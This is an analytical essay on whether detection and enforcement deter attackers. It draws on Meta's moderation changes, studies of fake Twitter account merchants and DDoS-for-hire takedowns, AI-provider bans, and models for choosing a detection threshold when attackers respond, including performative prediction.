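In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before they removed content. Meta would wait for a user to report less serious violations before acting on them. He acknowledged that these changes meant Meta would catch less of the harmful material, but said the filters had been removing too many posts that broke no rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta would also more often require several reviewers to agree before it removed a post.

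The Facebook study's estimates imply that if Meta only hid the comments of 1,000 first offenders near the old threshold instead of deleting them, it would intervene about 117 more times in the next week. That assumes Meta judges later comments by the old standard. Under the new one, it would miss some of the additional violations, so it could remove fewer comments even as users broke the rules more often.

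According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. For bullying and harassment, the number fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. A higher threshold for removal would lower both numbers even if nobody changed what they posted.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), 10% to 20% of removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and by the end of March 2025 the company had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta attributed the drop partly to higher thresholds, but it had also switched off some systems that made too many errors and given others more information.

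The most relevant measure, the amount of rule-breaking content on the platforms, "largely remained unchanged for most problem areas," according to EMARKETER. This seems to count against a large rise in violations during those three months. But if Meta removed fewer violations and users posted as many as before, the amount left online should have grown. It may have stayed the same because many of the posts that Meta stopped removing had broken no rules, or because removals were too small a share of the total to matter. A small fall in the number of violations users posted could also have offset the fall in removals.

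These figures can't show whether the higher thresholds changed how often users broke the rules. Meta changed several parts of its enforcement at the same time, and the figures include no comparable group of users still under the old thresholds. Meta could have measured the effect by raising the thresholds first in some randomly chosen regions and having people check random samples of posts in every region.

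## Observation: professional attackers after bans and takedowns

Unlike most of the Facebook users who received warnings, people who sell spam accounts or attacks on websites would lose income by stopping, and they already expect platforms and police to act against them. Researchers have tracked both trades through crackdowns. Both began to recover within weeks, but some interventions reduced attacks for longer than others.

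### Fake accounts on Twitter

Spammers on a social network need accounts, and many buy them from merchants who register them in bulk. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, studied this market with Twitter's permission. Between June 2012 and April 2013, they bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, ordering every two weeks where they could. The median price was 4 cents an account, and merchants filled 70% of orders within a day. The team spent a little over $5,000, according to Krebs on Security (2013).

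At that time, Twitter usually suspended such accounts only after someone had used them for spam. Merchants could therefore stockpile accounts, and half of those they sold were more than a month old. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed idle.

The purchases gave the researchers a large sample of attacks that the platform had missed. They used patterns in how each merchant named and registered accounts to build a classifier, which recognized 95% of the accounts they had bought. When they applied it to a year of registrations, it flagged several million accounts. In active months, the 27 merchants had registered 10% to 20% of all accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam.

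Twitter then suspended the flagged accounts, including those the merchants had not yet sold. Owners asked for only 0.08% of the suspended accounts back, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent, so the classifier seems to have flagged few honest users.

The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks, and 90% of the accounts arrived already suspended. One merchant explained, "All of the stock got suspended," and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% arrived suspended.

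Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in prices, but buyers paid more for each account that worked. At 4 cents per account, a working account cost 40 cents when nine in ten were useless, and about 9 cents two weeks later. Merchants who replaced useless accounts for free bore part of this increase.

The drop in supply looks like incapacitation, because the merchants had lost their stock and resumed selling as soon as they had registered more accounts. Twitter could not fine or arrest them, and registering an account cost little. When Twitter made them solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, 92% of their attempts failed, yet they still registered thousands of accounts. As in the simple model of blocking without a sanction, a high failure rate does not deter people whose attempts cost little.

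The study did not measure whether the suspensions reduced spam. Even at 40 cents, an account may have been a small expense for a successful spammer. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the merchants earned $127,000 to $459,000 a year selling Twitter accounts, and cite research in which spam programs selling pharmaceuticals brought in $12 million to $92 million.

Requirements at registration raised prices more reliably. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 without one. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for about 10 cents each and phone-verified ones for 45 cents to $1.50, though the researchers could not check that these offers were genuine. The prices are more than a decade old, so the ratios are more informative than the amounts.

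### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers seem to be young gamers who want to knock opponents offline. Each attack requires an operator to run the service and a customer to order the attack, and the police can try to deter either one.

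In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared several kinds of intervention. They used decoy machines, which imitate the servers attackers use to amplify their traffic, to count attacks, and checked the results against the totals that booters publish to attract customers. Neither count depends on how many attackers the police catch, so neither has the ambiguity of the marketplace's monthly catch.

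To estimate the effect of each intervention, they used an interrupted time series. This method predicts how many attacks would have occurred without the intervention from the earlier trend and the usual seasonal pattern, and attributes the difference to the intervention. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + bt + s + cD,

where a is the starting level, b is the trend, s is the usual effect of the month, and D is 1 in the weeks the intervention affected and 0 in all others. The percentage change is eᶜ − 1. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, c was −0.393, so attacks were 32% below the prediction.

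The model shows five significant drops. Multiplying the size of each by its length gives a rough measure of the attacks prevented, in weeks of normal activity:

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
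| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| Court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |

By this measure, the most effective intervention was closing the section of the internet forum HackForums where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner decided to close it after a phone call with an FBI agent. Afterward, booters could still launch attacks, but new customers had more trouble finding a booter.

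Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about sentences has no consistent effect on attacks. Attacks did not drop significantly after a British court sentenced the operator of the booter Titaniumstresser to two years in custody in April 2017, but they fell by 24% after the man linked to vDOS received only a suspended sentence. Collier and colleagues also note that other events may have disrupted the market around the time of the Mirai sentence.

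Overlapping events are a problem for the whole method, because c measures the combined effect of events that happen in the same week. In the two months before HackForums closed its booter section, police arrested the alleged operators of vDOS and of another booter, LizardStresser. Five weeks after the closure, police in 13 countries acted against booter customers and made 34 arrests. The model cannot divide the 30% drop among these events, so it does not separately estimate the effect of arrests.

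The researchers also looked for drops first, then matched them to events in the news. With about a dozen candidates in less than three years, some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries provide a partial check. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in Germany, France, Poland and the United States but not in Russia, where offenders have less reason to fear extradition. In the Netherlands, whose police led the operation, attacks rose by 146% for four weeks. Collier and colleagues think these were reprisals.

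### Warning the customers

Police advertising offers stronger evidence because it reached one country and not another. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google ads telling people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on targets in the UK and the US, using an index set to 100 for both countries in June 2016. The slope of the UK trend line fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. A court case or holiday that affected the whole market should have shown up in both countries. The comparison assumes that British customers mostly attack British targets, because the data include only the victims' countries.

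The advertising campaign stopped the growth in attacks but did not reduce their number, which suggests that it deterred new customers and had little effect on existing ones. Growth resumed a few months after the advertisements ended. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed short-term effects.

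Collier and colleagues attribute this effect to the culture around booters, which relied on a widespread belief that the attacks did little harm and were practically legal. They argue that the effect was not deterrence in the classical sense, in which an intervention changes how offenders weigh their risks. But under the attacker's rule, learning about a penalty can deter someone even if p stays the same.

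### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and the authorities charged six people in the United States. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost domains in the first wave. The researchers hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could count the visitors.

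Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, with a median delay of 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. But traffic to their new addresses was 80% to 90% lower than to the old ones.

The number of attacks recovered anyway. Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. They used four sources of data and also estimated the change over the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. Their coefficients translate into these changes:

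| Source of data | Christmas 2022, after the takedown | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy machines | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy machines | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Customers of the security company NETSCOUT | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

The NETSCOUT row covers only attacks that use UDP, the type most associated with booters. In three of the four sources, the drop in attacks in 2021 was almost as large as the drop in 2022, or slightly larger. If Christmas 2021 was typical, the takedown may have had little effect on those three measures, while the AmpPot figures suggest a large effect.

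Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may combine the effects of the takedown and the holiday. The model cannot separate the two, because the data cover only two Christmases and each has its own term in the equation. They still think the takedown contributed, because all four sources show a significant fall in 2022 and NETSCOUT recorded its lowest level of UDP attacks then.

The 2019 study has a similar weakness. All three Christmases in its data fall within periods that the model attributes to an intervention: the HackForums closure, the vDOS sentence and the FBI seizures. The model therefore could not estimate the usual effect of Christmas separately, and the three-week drop after the vDOS sentence, which began on 19 December, may be partly due to the holiday. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the 2018 seizures, found a smaller reduction in attacks. Collier and colleagues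 suggest the difference arose because that study covered only four months and did not account for seasonal changes.

The second wave came in May, away from Christmas, and had no significant effect in any of the four sources. The NETSCOUT data and the booters' own totals make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. Most of the booters in the second wave had already lost most of their visitors, so this result is weak evidence about what a large takedown in an ordinary month would achieve.

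A change in the form of attack can also look like deterrence. After the 2018 seizures, the decoy machines' attack counts leveled off, but the booters' own totals began growing again in March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe that customers had moved to types of attack that the decoys couldn't record. Vu and colleagues found no significant change after the 2022 takedown in NETSCOUT's count of TCP attacks, which the decoy machines don't record.

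### What sellers and customers could replace

A domain name is as easy to replace as a cheap marketplace account. After the second wave of takedowns, half of the booters had a working site within about two hours of registering a new domain, but they found it harder to win back their customers.

Disrupting payments can have a similar effect on customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. But vDOS probably stayed profitable despite losing most of these customers, until the police arrested its operators.

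Some operators seem to have been afraid. Of the 23 booters that never returned after the first wave, two openly gave up and offered their domains and software for sale. The day after the seizures, one operator wrote that this source of income was risky and that more police action was coming. But several other booters had left the market in the weeks before the seizures, so some of the 23 might have closed anyway.

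An operator whom the police can identify risks arrest as well as the loss of his domain. Arresting him also prevents him from opening a new site the next day, though Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to be effective. Fear of arrest has less effect on the market as a whole if someone else is ready to take the operator's place.

The number of substitutes helps explain why the market recovered in 2023 even though the seized booters did not. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and new small booters made up the rest. Customers also knew of other booters, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the warning page arrived from more than one seized site. The 2018 seizures removed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market.

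The HackForums closure may have had a longer effect because the forum had helped customers find substitutes. A new forum for booters attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018, and later attempts to replace it failed. By 2022, booters were advertising through their own chat channels, so the police had no central forum left to close.

The police also tried to frighten customers directly. Around the time of the first wave, the National Crime Agency ran fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest dropped sharply after about a week. The agency revealed the scheme in March 2023. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, argues that customers who suspect the next booter belongs to the police have a powerful reason to stay away.

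Customers seem to have become more worried. Users of HackForums talked more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier, and few still claimed that booters were legal. On the Telegram channels of the seized booters, messages fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months. But the number of attacks had recovered by then. The worried customers may have been a minority, or others may have taken their place. People who still post on a public forum may also differ from those who buy attacks.

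Booter customers are unusually easy to frighten. Only about 2% of visits to the warning page came through public proxy servers, and none came through the anonymity network Tor, which suggests few customers took precautions against the police. The police have mostly warned customers rather than prosecuted them because they believe many are minors. In December 2024, they announced they had identified 300 users for further action, which makes their warnings more credible.

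Attackers in more lucrative or more established trades seem harder to deter. The ransomware group LockBit, which extorts money by locking its victims' files, resurfaced a week after an international operation against it. Research cited by Collier and colleagues found that a police operation against online drug markets reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no lasting effect on trade. Another study they cite found that sales on a drug market rose after a widely reported sentencing. Drug buyers already know their purchases are illegal, so news of a conviction may advertise the market more than it warns them.

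Hackers who work for a state have even less reason to stop, because their own government is unlikely to arrest them and pays them whether or not an attack earns money. The evidence on them is limited. Vu and colleagues cite an analysis of the takedown of Moobot, a network of hijacked routers that US authorities linked to Russian military intelligence. Scans for vulnerable routers fell at about the same time, but the change was not significant. Even a clear drop would not have shown whether the hackers had stopped or switched to other equipment.

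### Bans from AI services

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about people they have banned for misusing their AI models, for example in fraud, hacking or propaganda. The reports can document what someone did before the ban, but not how much misuse the ban prevented.

Suppose a company bans 100 scammers and catches 20 of them again over the next three months. The other 80 may have given up, returned without being recognized, or moved to another provider or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account. The company's own records look the same in all three cases. If another company later reports banning one of the 80, that confirms one case of displacement but does not show how common displacement is.

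The number of bans over time is as ambiguous as the marketplace's monthly catch. Companies also choose which cases to describe. The published cases could overstate how often banned users come back, because a group that returns may make a more interesting case than one that disappears. They could also understate it, because companies cannot report returns they fail to notice.

The booter researchers avoided this problem because their decoy machines recorded attacks from any booter, so a customer who switched services still appeared in the count. But researchers can't tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it, or whether a person did. Counting fraudulent emails before and after a wave of bans would measure the harm that matters to victims, but many other things change the volume of fraud, so the count would miss a small effect.

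A company could still test whether the wording of a ban notice affects deterrence. It could randomly send some banned users a plain notice and others a notice that explains the legal consequences, then compare how many from each group it catches again. A lower rate in the second group could mean that the warning deterred people, or that it made them more careful to hide who they were. To tell the two apart, the company would need a way to recognize returning users that doesn't depend on how careful they are. Even then, it would need help from other providers to learn how many had switched to them.

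## Choosing a threshold when attackers respond

Facebook users broke fewer rules after a deletion, while the merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts registered new ones and kept selling. A platform that lowers its detector's threshold could see either reaction, and whether the change is worthwhile can depend on which one occurs.

Suppose a marketplace receives 100,000 honest listings and 1,000 fraudulent ones a day. Each fraud that reaches buyers costs 5, and each honest listing the platform removes by mistake costs 1. With a lenient threshold, the detector flags 70% of fraud and 0.5% of honest listings. With a strict one, it flags 90% and 1.7%. If A is the attack volume, N the number of honest listings, d the damage from a missed attack and w the cost of a false alarm, the daily loss is

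L = A(1 − P_D)d + N·P_F·w.

| Threshold and response | Attacks | Missed | Damage | Cost of false alarms | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Strict, attacks unchanged | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 1,700 | 2,200 |
| Strict, attacks halve | 500 | 50 | 250 | 1,700 | 1,950 |
| Strict, attackers triple their attempts | 3,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 3,200 |
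| Strict, attackers adapt and 60% are caught | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 3,700 |

If attackers don't respond, the lenient threshold is better. The strict one flags another 1,400 listings a day, of which 200 are fraudulent, so it prevents 1,000 in damage and adds 1,200 in false alarms. The strict threshold is better only if it cuts attacks by more than 40%.

Attackers who need 300 successful frauds a day triple their attempts, so the platform pays for more false alarms and prevents no damage. Even the lenient detector is a waste against these attackers. If they still stopped at 300 successful frauds without any detector, they would need only 300 attempts, and the loss would be 1,500.

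A 40% cut in attacks is a lot to expect. Suppose each fraudster attacks once a week, and a catch halves the chance that he attacks the following week, which is roughly the effect of a deletion on first offenders' violations on Facebook. At the lenient threshold, which detects 70% of attacks, the following week's attacks are 35% lower than if catches had no effect. At the strict threshold, which detects 90%, they are 45% lower. Switching from the lenient threshold to the strict one therefore cuts attacks by only about 15%. To reach 40%, each catch would have to prevent 83% of the fraudster's later attacks, unless the strict threshold also deterred people who had not been caught.

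### What deterrence adds to the rule

Suppose the platform lowers its threshold slightly, so that P_D rises by ΔP_D and P_F by ΔP_F. If attack volume stays fixed, this prevents A·d·ΔP_D in damage and adds N·w·ΔP_F in false alarms. It is worthwhile if

ΔP_D/ΔP_F > Nw/(Ad).

In the example the right-hand side is 20, so each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate has to raise the detection rate by at least 20 points. This is the same as flagging a listing if its chance of being fraudulent exceeds one in six, since a missed fraud costs five times as much as a false alarm.

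Now let attack volume fall by a fraction a·ΔP_D when the detection rate rises by ΔP_D. That removes A·a·ΔP_D attacks, of which the detector would have missed a share 1 − P_D. The saving is therefore A·a·ΔP_D·(1 − P_D)d, and the condition becomes

ΔP_D/ΔP_F > Nw/(Ad[1 + a(1 − P_D)]).

If each additional percentage point of detection cuts attacks by 2%, a is 2. At a detection rate of 70%, the term in brackets is 1.6 and the required ratio drops from 20 to 12.5. The platform should then flag listings with at least a one-in-nine chance of being fraudulent. Most of the additional flagged listings would still be honest, but some of the benefit now comes from deterring fraud.

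If attackers make up for being caught by trying more often, a is negative. For fraudsters who need a fixed number of successes, a equals −1/(1 − P_D). The term in brackets is then zero, so no additional false alarm is worthwhile.

The formula works when attackers respond gradually. If all attackers have the same payoffs, attack volume may hardly change until P_D reaches the critical rate μ/β and then collapse, so the platform has to compare whole settings, as in the table. If attackers don't notice that the threshold has changed, a is zero.

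The fixed-volume rule can also help interpret an existing threshold. Meta's 95% rule for banning advertisers minimizes the loss if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer alone. If bans also deter other scammers, a wrongful ban would have to be even worse to justify the same threshold.

### When deterrence adds little

Deterring an attack saves only what the attack would have cost. Under the strict threshold, the detector would have caught 90 of every 100 attacks anyway, so deterring all 100 prevents 10 successful frauds and saves 50. Under the lenient threshold, deterring 100 attacks would save 150. If the detector caught 99% of attacks, deterring 100 would save 5.

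Deterrence therefore matters least where the detector is best. Even if the strict threshold stopped every attack, the platform would lose 1,700 a day to false alarms, which is 300 less than it loses with the lenient threshold.

The comparison changes if the platform also has to spend money handling the attacks it catches. Suppose staff spend 1 on each fraud the detector flags, and the cost of a false alarm already includes review time. With attack volume fixed, the lenient threshold now costs 2,700 and the strict one 3,100, so the strict one looks worse than before. But each deterred attack now saves 1.4 under the strict threshold instead of 0.5, so a 29% fall in attacks is enough to justify it. Handling costs also make persistent attackers more damaging. If they triple their attempts, the loss under the strict threshold is 5,900, compared with 3,200 without handling costs.

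Damage that a catch cannot undo has the same effect. If a fraudster can steal a buyer's bank details before the platform removes his listing, preventing the attempt is worth more than catching it.

### Whose losses count

The result also depends on who bears the damage. Jacobs's *Meta is still profiting from scam ads despite promises to crack down*, based on the Reuters documents, reports that Meta estimates ads with signs of fraud bring in about $7 billion a year and expects fines of at most $1 billion. A company that counted only those two figures would lose money by catching scammers and more by deterring them. BestMediaInfo's *Meta made billions from scam ads, reports say; company disputes figures* adds that in the first half of 2025, Meta limited action against questionable advertisers to avoid losing more than $135 million in revenue. Meta says that fraud undermines the trust its advertising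 business depends on. If so, missed scams would cost the company more than the fines alone.

A platform may also ignore the harm its threshold causes elsewhere. Suppose the strict threshold halves attacks on the marketplace because 500 a day move to a rival that catches 70% of them. The marketplace's loss falls from 2,000 to 1,950, but the rival's buyers suffer 750 in new damage. A regulator who counted both losses would keep the lenient threshold.

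### Measuring the response

To use the formula, the platform needs to know how attack volume responds to its detector. It can combine several measurements:

| Measurement | Can it tell evasion from deterrence? | Can it tell displacement from deterrence? |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of unflagged items | Yes, if auditors recognize the attacks | No |
| Comparison around the threshold | Only with audits | No |
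| Staggered rollout | Only with audits | Only between parts of the platform |
| Tracking linked accounts | Only with audits | Only for attackers it can still link |
| Tracking other targets | No | Yes, for the targets it covers |

**Random audits.** Suppose the marketplace switches to the strict threshold and catches 600 frauds a day. Attacks may have fallen to 667 a day, with 90% caught, or stayed at 1,000, with 60% caught. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged listings can help distinguish the two cases, because it would contain about 7 frauds in the first and 40 in the second. To save effort, auditors can check a larger share of the high-scoring listings and give each of those less weight in the estimate.

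Auditors miss attacks that fool people as well as the classifier, so evasion looks like deterrence. Complaints from buyers can reveal these frauds later, but the number of complaints also depends on whether people think complaining helps. Meta says user complaints about scam ads fell by more than half in 18 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*. Jacobs reports that documents from 2023 indicated Meta was ignoring or misclassifying about 96% of valid scam reports, so some users may have given up reporting.

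Platforms also publish figures that look like detection rates but measure something else. Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage leaves out scam ads the company never removed. A platform that finds 92 frauds itself, removes 8 after complaints and misses another 900 could report the same 92%, although its detector catches only 9% of fraud.

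A marketplace can improve on the Facebook study's method by flagging a random half of the listings with scores close to the threshold. Apart from the flag, the two groups then differ only by chance, even if some sellers can control their scores. If the marketplace also audits a sample of both groups' later listings, it can distinguish fraudsters who stopped from those who learned to evade the detector.

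This comparison measures how getting caught affects the sellers who are caught. It doesn't measure general deterrence, because sellers in both groups have heard the same news about the platform's enforcement. It also leaves out newcomers who decide not to start.

**Staggered rollout.** To measure general deterrence, the platform can introduce the strict threshold in randomly chosen categories or regions at different times. Comparing them in the same week removes the effect of holidays, which made the booter takedowns hard to evaluate. But attackers who move between categories or regions distort the result. Suppose ten categories each receive 100 attacks. The platform tightens five, and 40 attacks from each of those move to the other five, spread evenly. The strict categories now have 60 attacks each and the others have 140. Attacks appear to be 57% lower under the strict threshold, but the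 total is still 1,000.

The platform would notice this if it counted attacks across all categories. It could also randomize larger units, such as countries, or leave some comparison categories that attract a different kind of fraudster. The rollout also has to last long enough for attackers to notice the change.

Phone numbers, devices and bank accounts can reveal that a banned seller has returned under another name. But a fraudster who replaces all of these looks the same to the platform as one who has quit. Banning linked accounts immediately can teach fraudsters which details to replace, so the platform may have to leave some of them running for a time with their payments on hold.

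To find attackers who have left, the platform needs outside data, such as reports from banks or rival marketplaces. According to Soha's *Meta bị cáo buộc che giấu quảng cáo lừa đảo*, a Vietnamese summary of the Reuters documents, verifying advertisers cut scam ads by up to 29% in some markets in Meta's tests. These local figures can overstate the total effect because blocked ads may run elsewhere, as they did after Taiwan's rule. Banks could help measure the total effect because they hear from victims wherever the ads ran.

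### Decision theory or game theory

Many firms don't consider how attackers will respond to a threshold. They estimate how common attacks are and choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, call this the decision-theoretic approach and compare it with a game-theoretic one, in which hackers adjust to the detector. They extended the comparison to fraud and auditing in *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004).

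They find that firms usually incur lower costs with game theory because decision theory often sets the detection rate too high or too low. The detector and costs from the earlier inspection model illustrate both errors. An investigation costs 1, a missed attack costs 10, and the platform commits to investigating everyone it flags. Suppose μ/β is just under 80%:

| Estimated share of attackers | Detection rate that decision theory chooses | False alarm rate | Actual share of attackers | Loss per user |
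|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 70% | 0.8% | 100% | 3.7 |
| 8.5% | 80% | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 29% | 90% | 24% | 0% | 0.24 |

If a platform expects few attackers, it chooses a detector too weak to deter them, and everyone attacks. If it expects many, it chooses a detector that raises more false alarms than deterrence requires. Only an estimate of 8.5% attackers leads to the best setting, and that estimate is also wrong, because nobody attacks at that setting.

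Decision theory can do as well as game theory, or better, if both sides move at the same time and the two approaches lead to similar settings. The equilibrium of a simultaneous game isn't the best outcome for the firm, so a slightly different setting can be better.

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge that game theory requires each user's payoffs, which are hard to estimate, while decision theory requires the probability of fraud, which is easier to obtain. In the example, an error in estimating payoffs can nearly cancel game theory's advantage. A platform that estimates μ/β at 75% and aims for exactly that detection rate loses 3.25 per user, almost as much as the platform that ignored attackers' response.

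Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, reply that decision analysis can handle opponents who respond, as long as the analyst chooses the inputs carefully. An analyst normally draws a tree with one branch for each option and assigns probabilities to what happens next. If the firm moves first and users have a single best response to each option, the analyst can assign that response to the option's branch, and the tree gives the same answer as the game. In the example, the probability of attack would be 1 on the branch for 70% detection and 0 on the branch for 90%.

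On this view, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's decision analysis is flawed because it assigns the same attack probability to every branch. The loss function with A depending on P_D avoids this and is otherwise ordinary decision analysis. But whoever fills in the tree still has to estimate how attackers would behave at each setting, either from their payoffs or from a rollout that measures a directly.

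Van Binsbergen and Marx concede that the method fails when both sides move at once. In an inspection game, for example, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The analyst can draw a tree for each side and revise the two trees in turn until they are consistent, but this process may never end. A standard decision analysis goes through the tree only once and cannot find the mixed equilibrium.

They also correct a technical step in the 2004 paper, though the correction hardly matters in practice. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan place the solution among settings where users strictly prefer honesty. No such setting is optimal, because the firm could always do better by moving a little closer to the point where users become indifferent. If users are indifferent at a detection rate of 80%, for example, both 80.1% and 80.01% deter everyone, but 80.01% causes fewer false alarms. The equilibrium is therefore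 at the point of indifference, with users choosing not to attack, as in Maschler's version of inspector leadership.

A firm can also learn over time how attackers respond. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, find that if a firm bases its estimate of hackers' effort on what it has observed, the gap between decision theory and game theory shrinks. How quickly it shrinks and how much the firm loses in the meantime depend on how the firm learns. Retraining a classifier on recent data is a similar way of learning, but it doesn't always settle on a good threshold.

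### Retraining on data the detector has changed

A prediction is called performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, measure a model by its performative risk,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that people generate when the model is in use, and ℓ for the loss on one item z. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.

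A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it generates, so that retraining wouldn't change it. The two can differ. In the opening example, the marketplace uses the lenient threshold and observes 1,000 attacks a day. On that data the strict threshold would give a loss of 2,200, so the marketplace keeps the lenient one, which gives a loss of 2,000. If switching to the strict threshold halved attacks, the loss would fall to 1,950, but the marketplace will never learn this from data it collects under the lenient one.

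There may also be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retraining fits the latest outcome, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Deterrence can produce the same cycle. Suppose the marketplace would receive 2,000 attacks a day under the lenient threshold and 400 under the strict one. Each month it chooses the threshold that would have been cheaper for the previous month's attacks:

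| Month | Threshold | Attacks per day | Daily loss | Expected loss after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenient | 2,000 | 3,500 | 2,700 |
| 2 | Strict | 400 | 1,900 | 1,100 |
| 3 | Lenient | 2,000 | 3,500 | 2,700 |
| 4 | Strict | 400 | 1,900 | 1,100 |

In month 2, the platform loosens the detector expecting to save 800 a day, but the attacks return and its loss rises by 1,600 instead. Over the whole cycle it loses an average of 2,700 a day, compared with 1,900 if it had kept the strict threshold. Training on all past months instead of only the latest one doesn't help here, because the average attack volume then stays around 1,200, where the two thresholds look equally good, and the platform still spends about half its time on each.

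This can happen without anyone deciding to loosen the detector. Suppose the platform always flags listings with more than a one-in-six chance of being fraudulent. Under the lenient threshold, 400 fraudulent and 1,200 honest listings a day fall in the group that only the strict threshold would flag, so a well-trained classifier gives this group an average score of 25%. Once deterrence has cut attacks to 400 a day, the group contains 80 fraudulent and 1,200 honest listings. After retraining, its average score is about 6%, and most of its listings fall below the cutoff. The scores drop because fraud has become rarer, even though the fraudulent listings look exactly as they did before.

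The usual performance figures can lead to the same mistake. The share of flagged listings that are fraudulent falls from 74% under the lenient threshold to 17% under the strict one, because so little fraud is left to catch. A manager who judged the detector by that share would think it had become worse.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

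ε < γ/b,

where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and b how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Without any one of these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. Stable and optimal models also lie close together if ε is small and the loss behaves well. None of this helps near the critical rate μ/β, where a small change in the threshold can turn a large number of attackers into honest users, or the reverse.

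According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), this theory assumes that people respond smoothly to the model, instead of working out their response from their payoffs. A platform therefore doesn't have to estimate μ and β, but it has to know that the response is gradual. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of evasion, loan applicants change features such as their number of credit lines to look safer, but the number who default stays fixed.

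*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work showing that learning can become more stable if the model and the population change at different speeds. Changing at different speeds doesn't help in the marketplace cycle, because neither threshold is stable. Retraining every six months instead of every month would only make each phase of the cycle longer.

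*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences the outcomes it predicts, if each update shrinks the predictions. Suppose fraud would make up 3% of listings if the platform predicted none, and each percentage point of predicted fraud leads to precautions that reduce actual fraud by 1.5 points. Starting from a prediction of 1%, retraining gives 1.5%, then 0.75%, then 1.9%, with larger and larger swings. Halving each new prediction makes the sequence settle at about 0.86%. Actual fraud is then 1.7%, so the platform has to double the prediction to get the true rate.

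Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. In the example, the prediction first rises by 0.5 points and then falls by 0.75. Dividing the second change by the first gives −1.5, which equals the effect of the predictions on fraud, so a one-point rise in predicted fraud lowers actual fraud by 1.5 points. The platform can use this to calculate, without further retraining, that predicted and actual fraud would agree at 1.2%. This stable prediction is accurate, but its threshold may not minimize the platform's costs.

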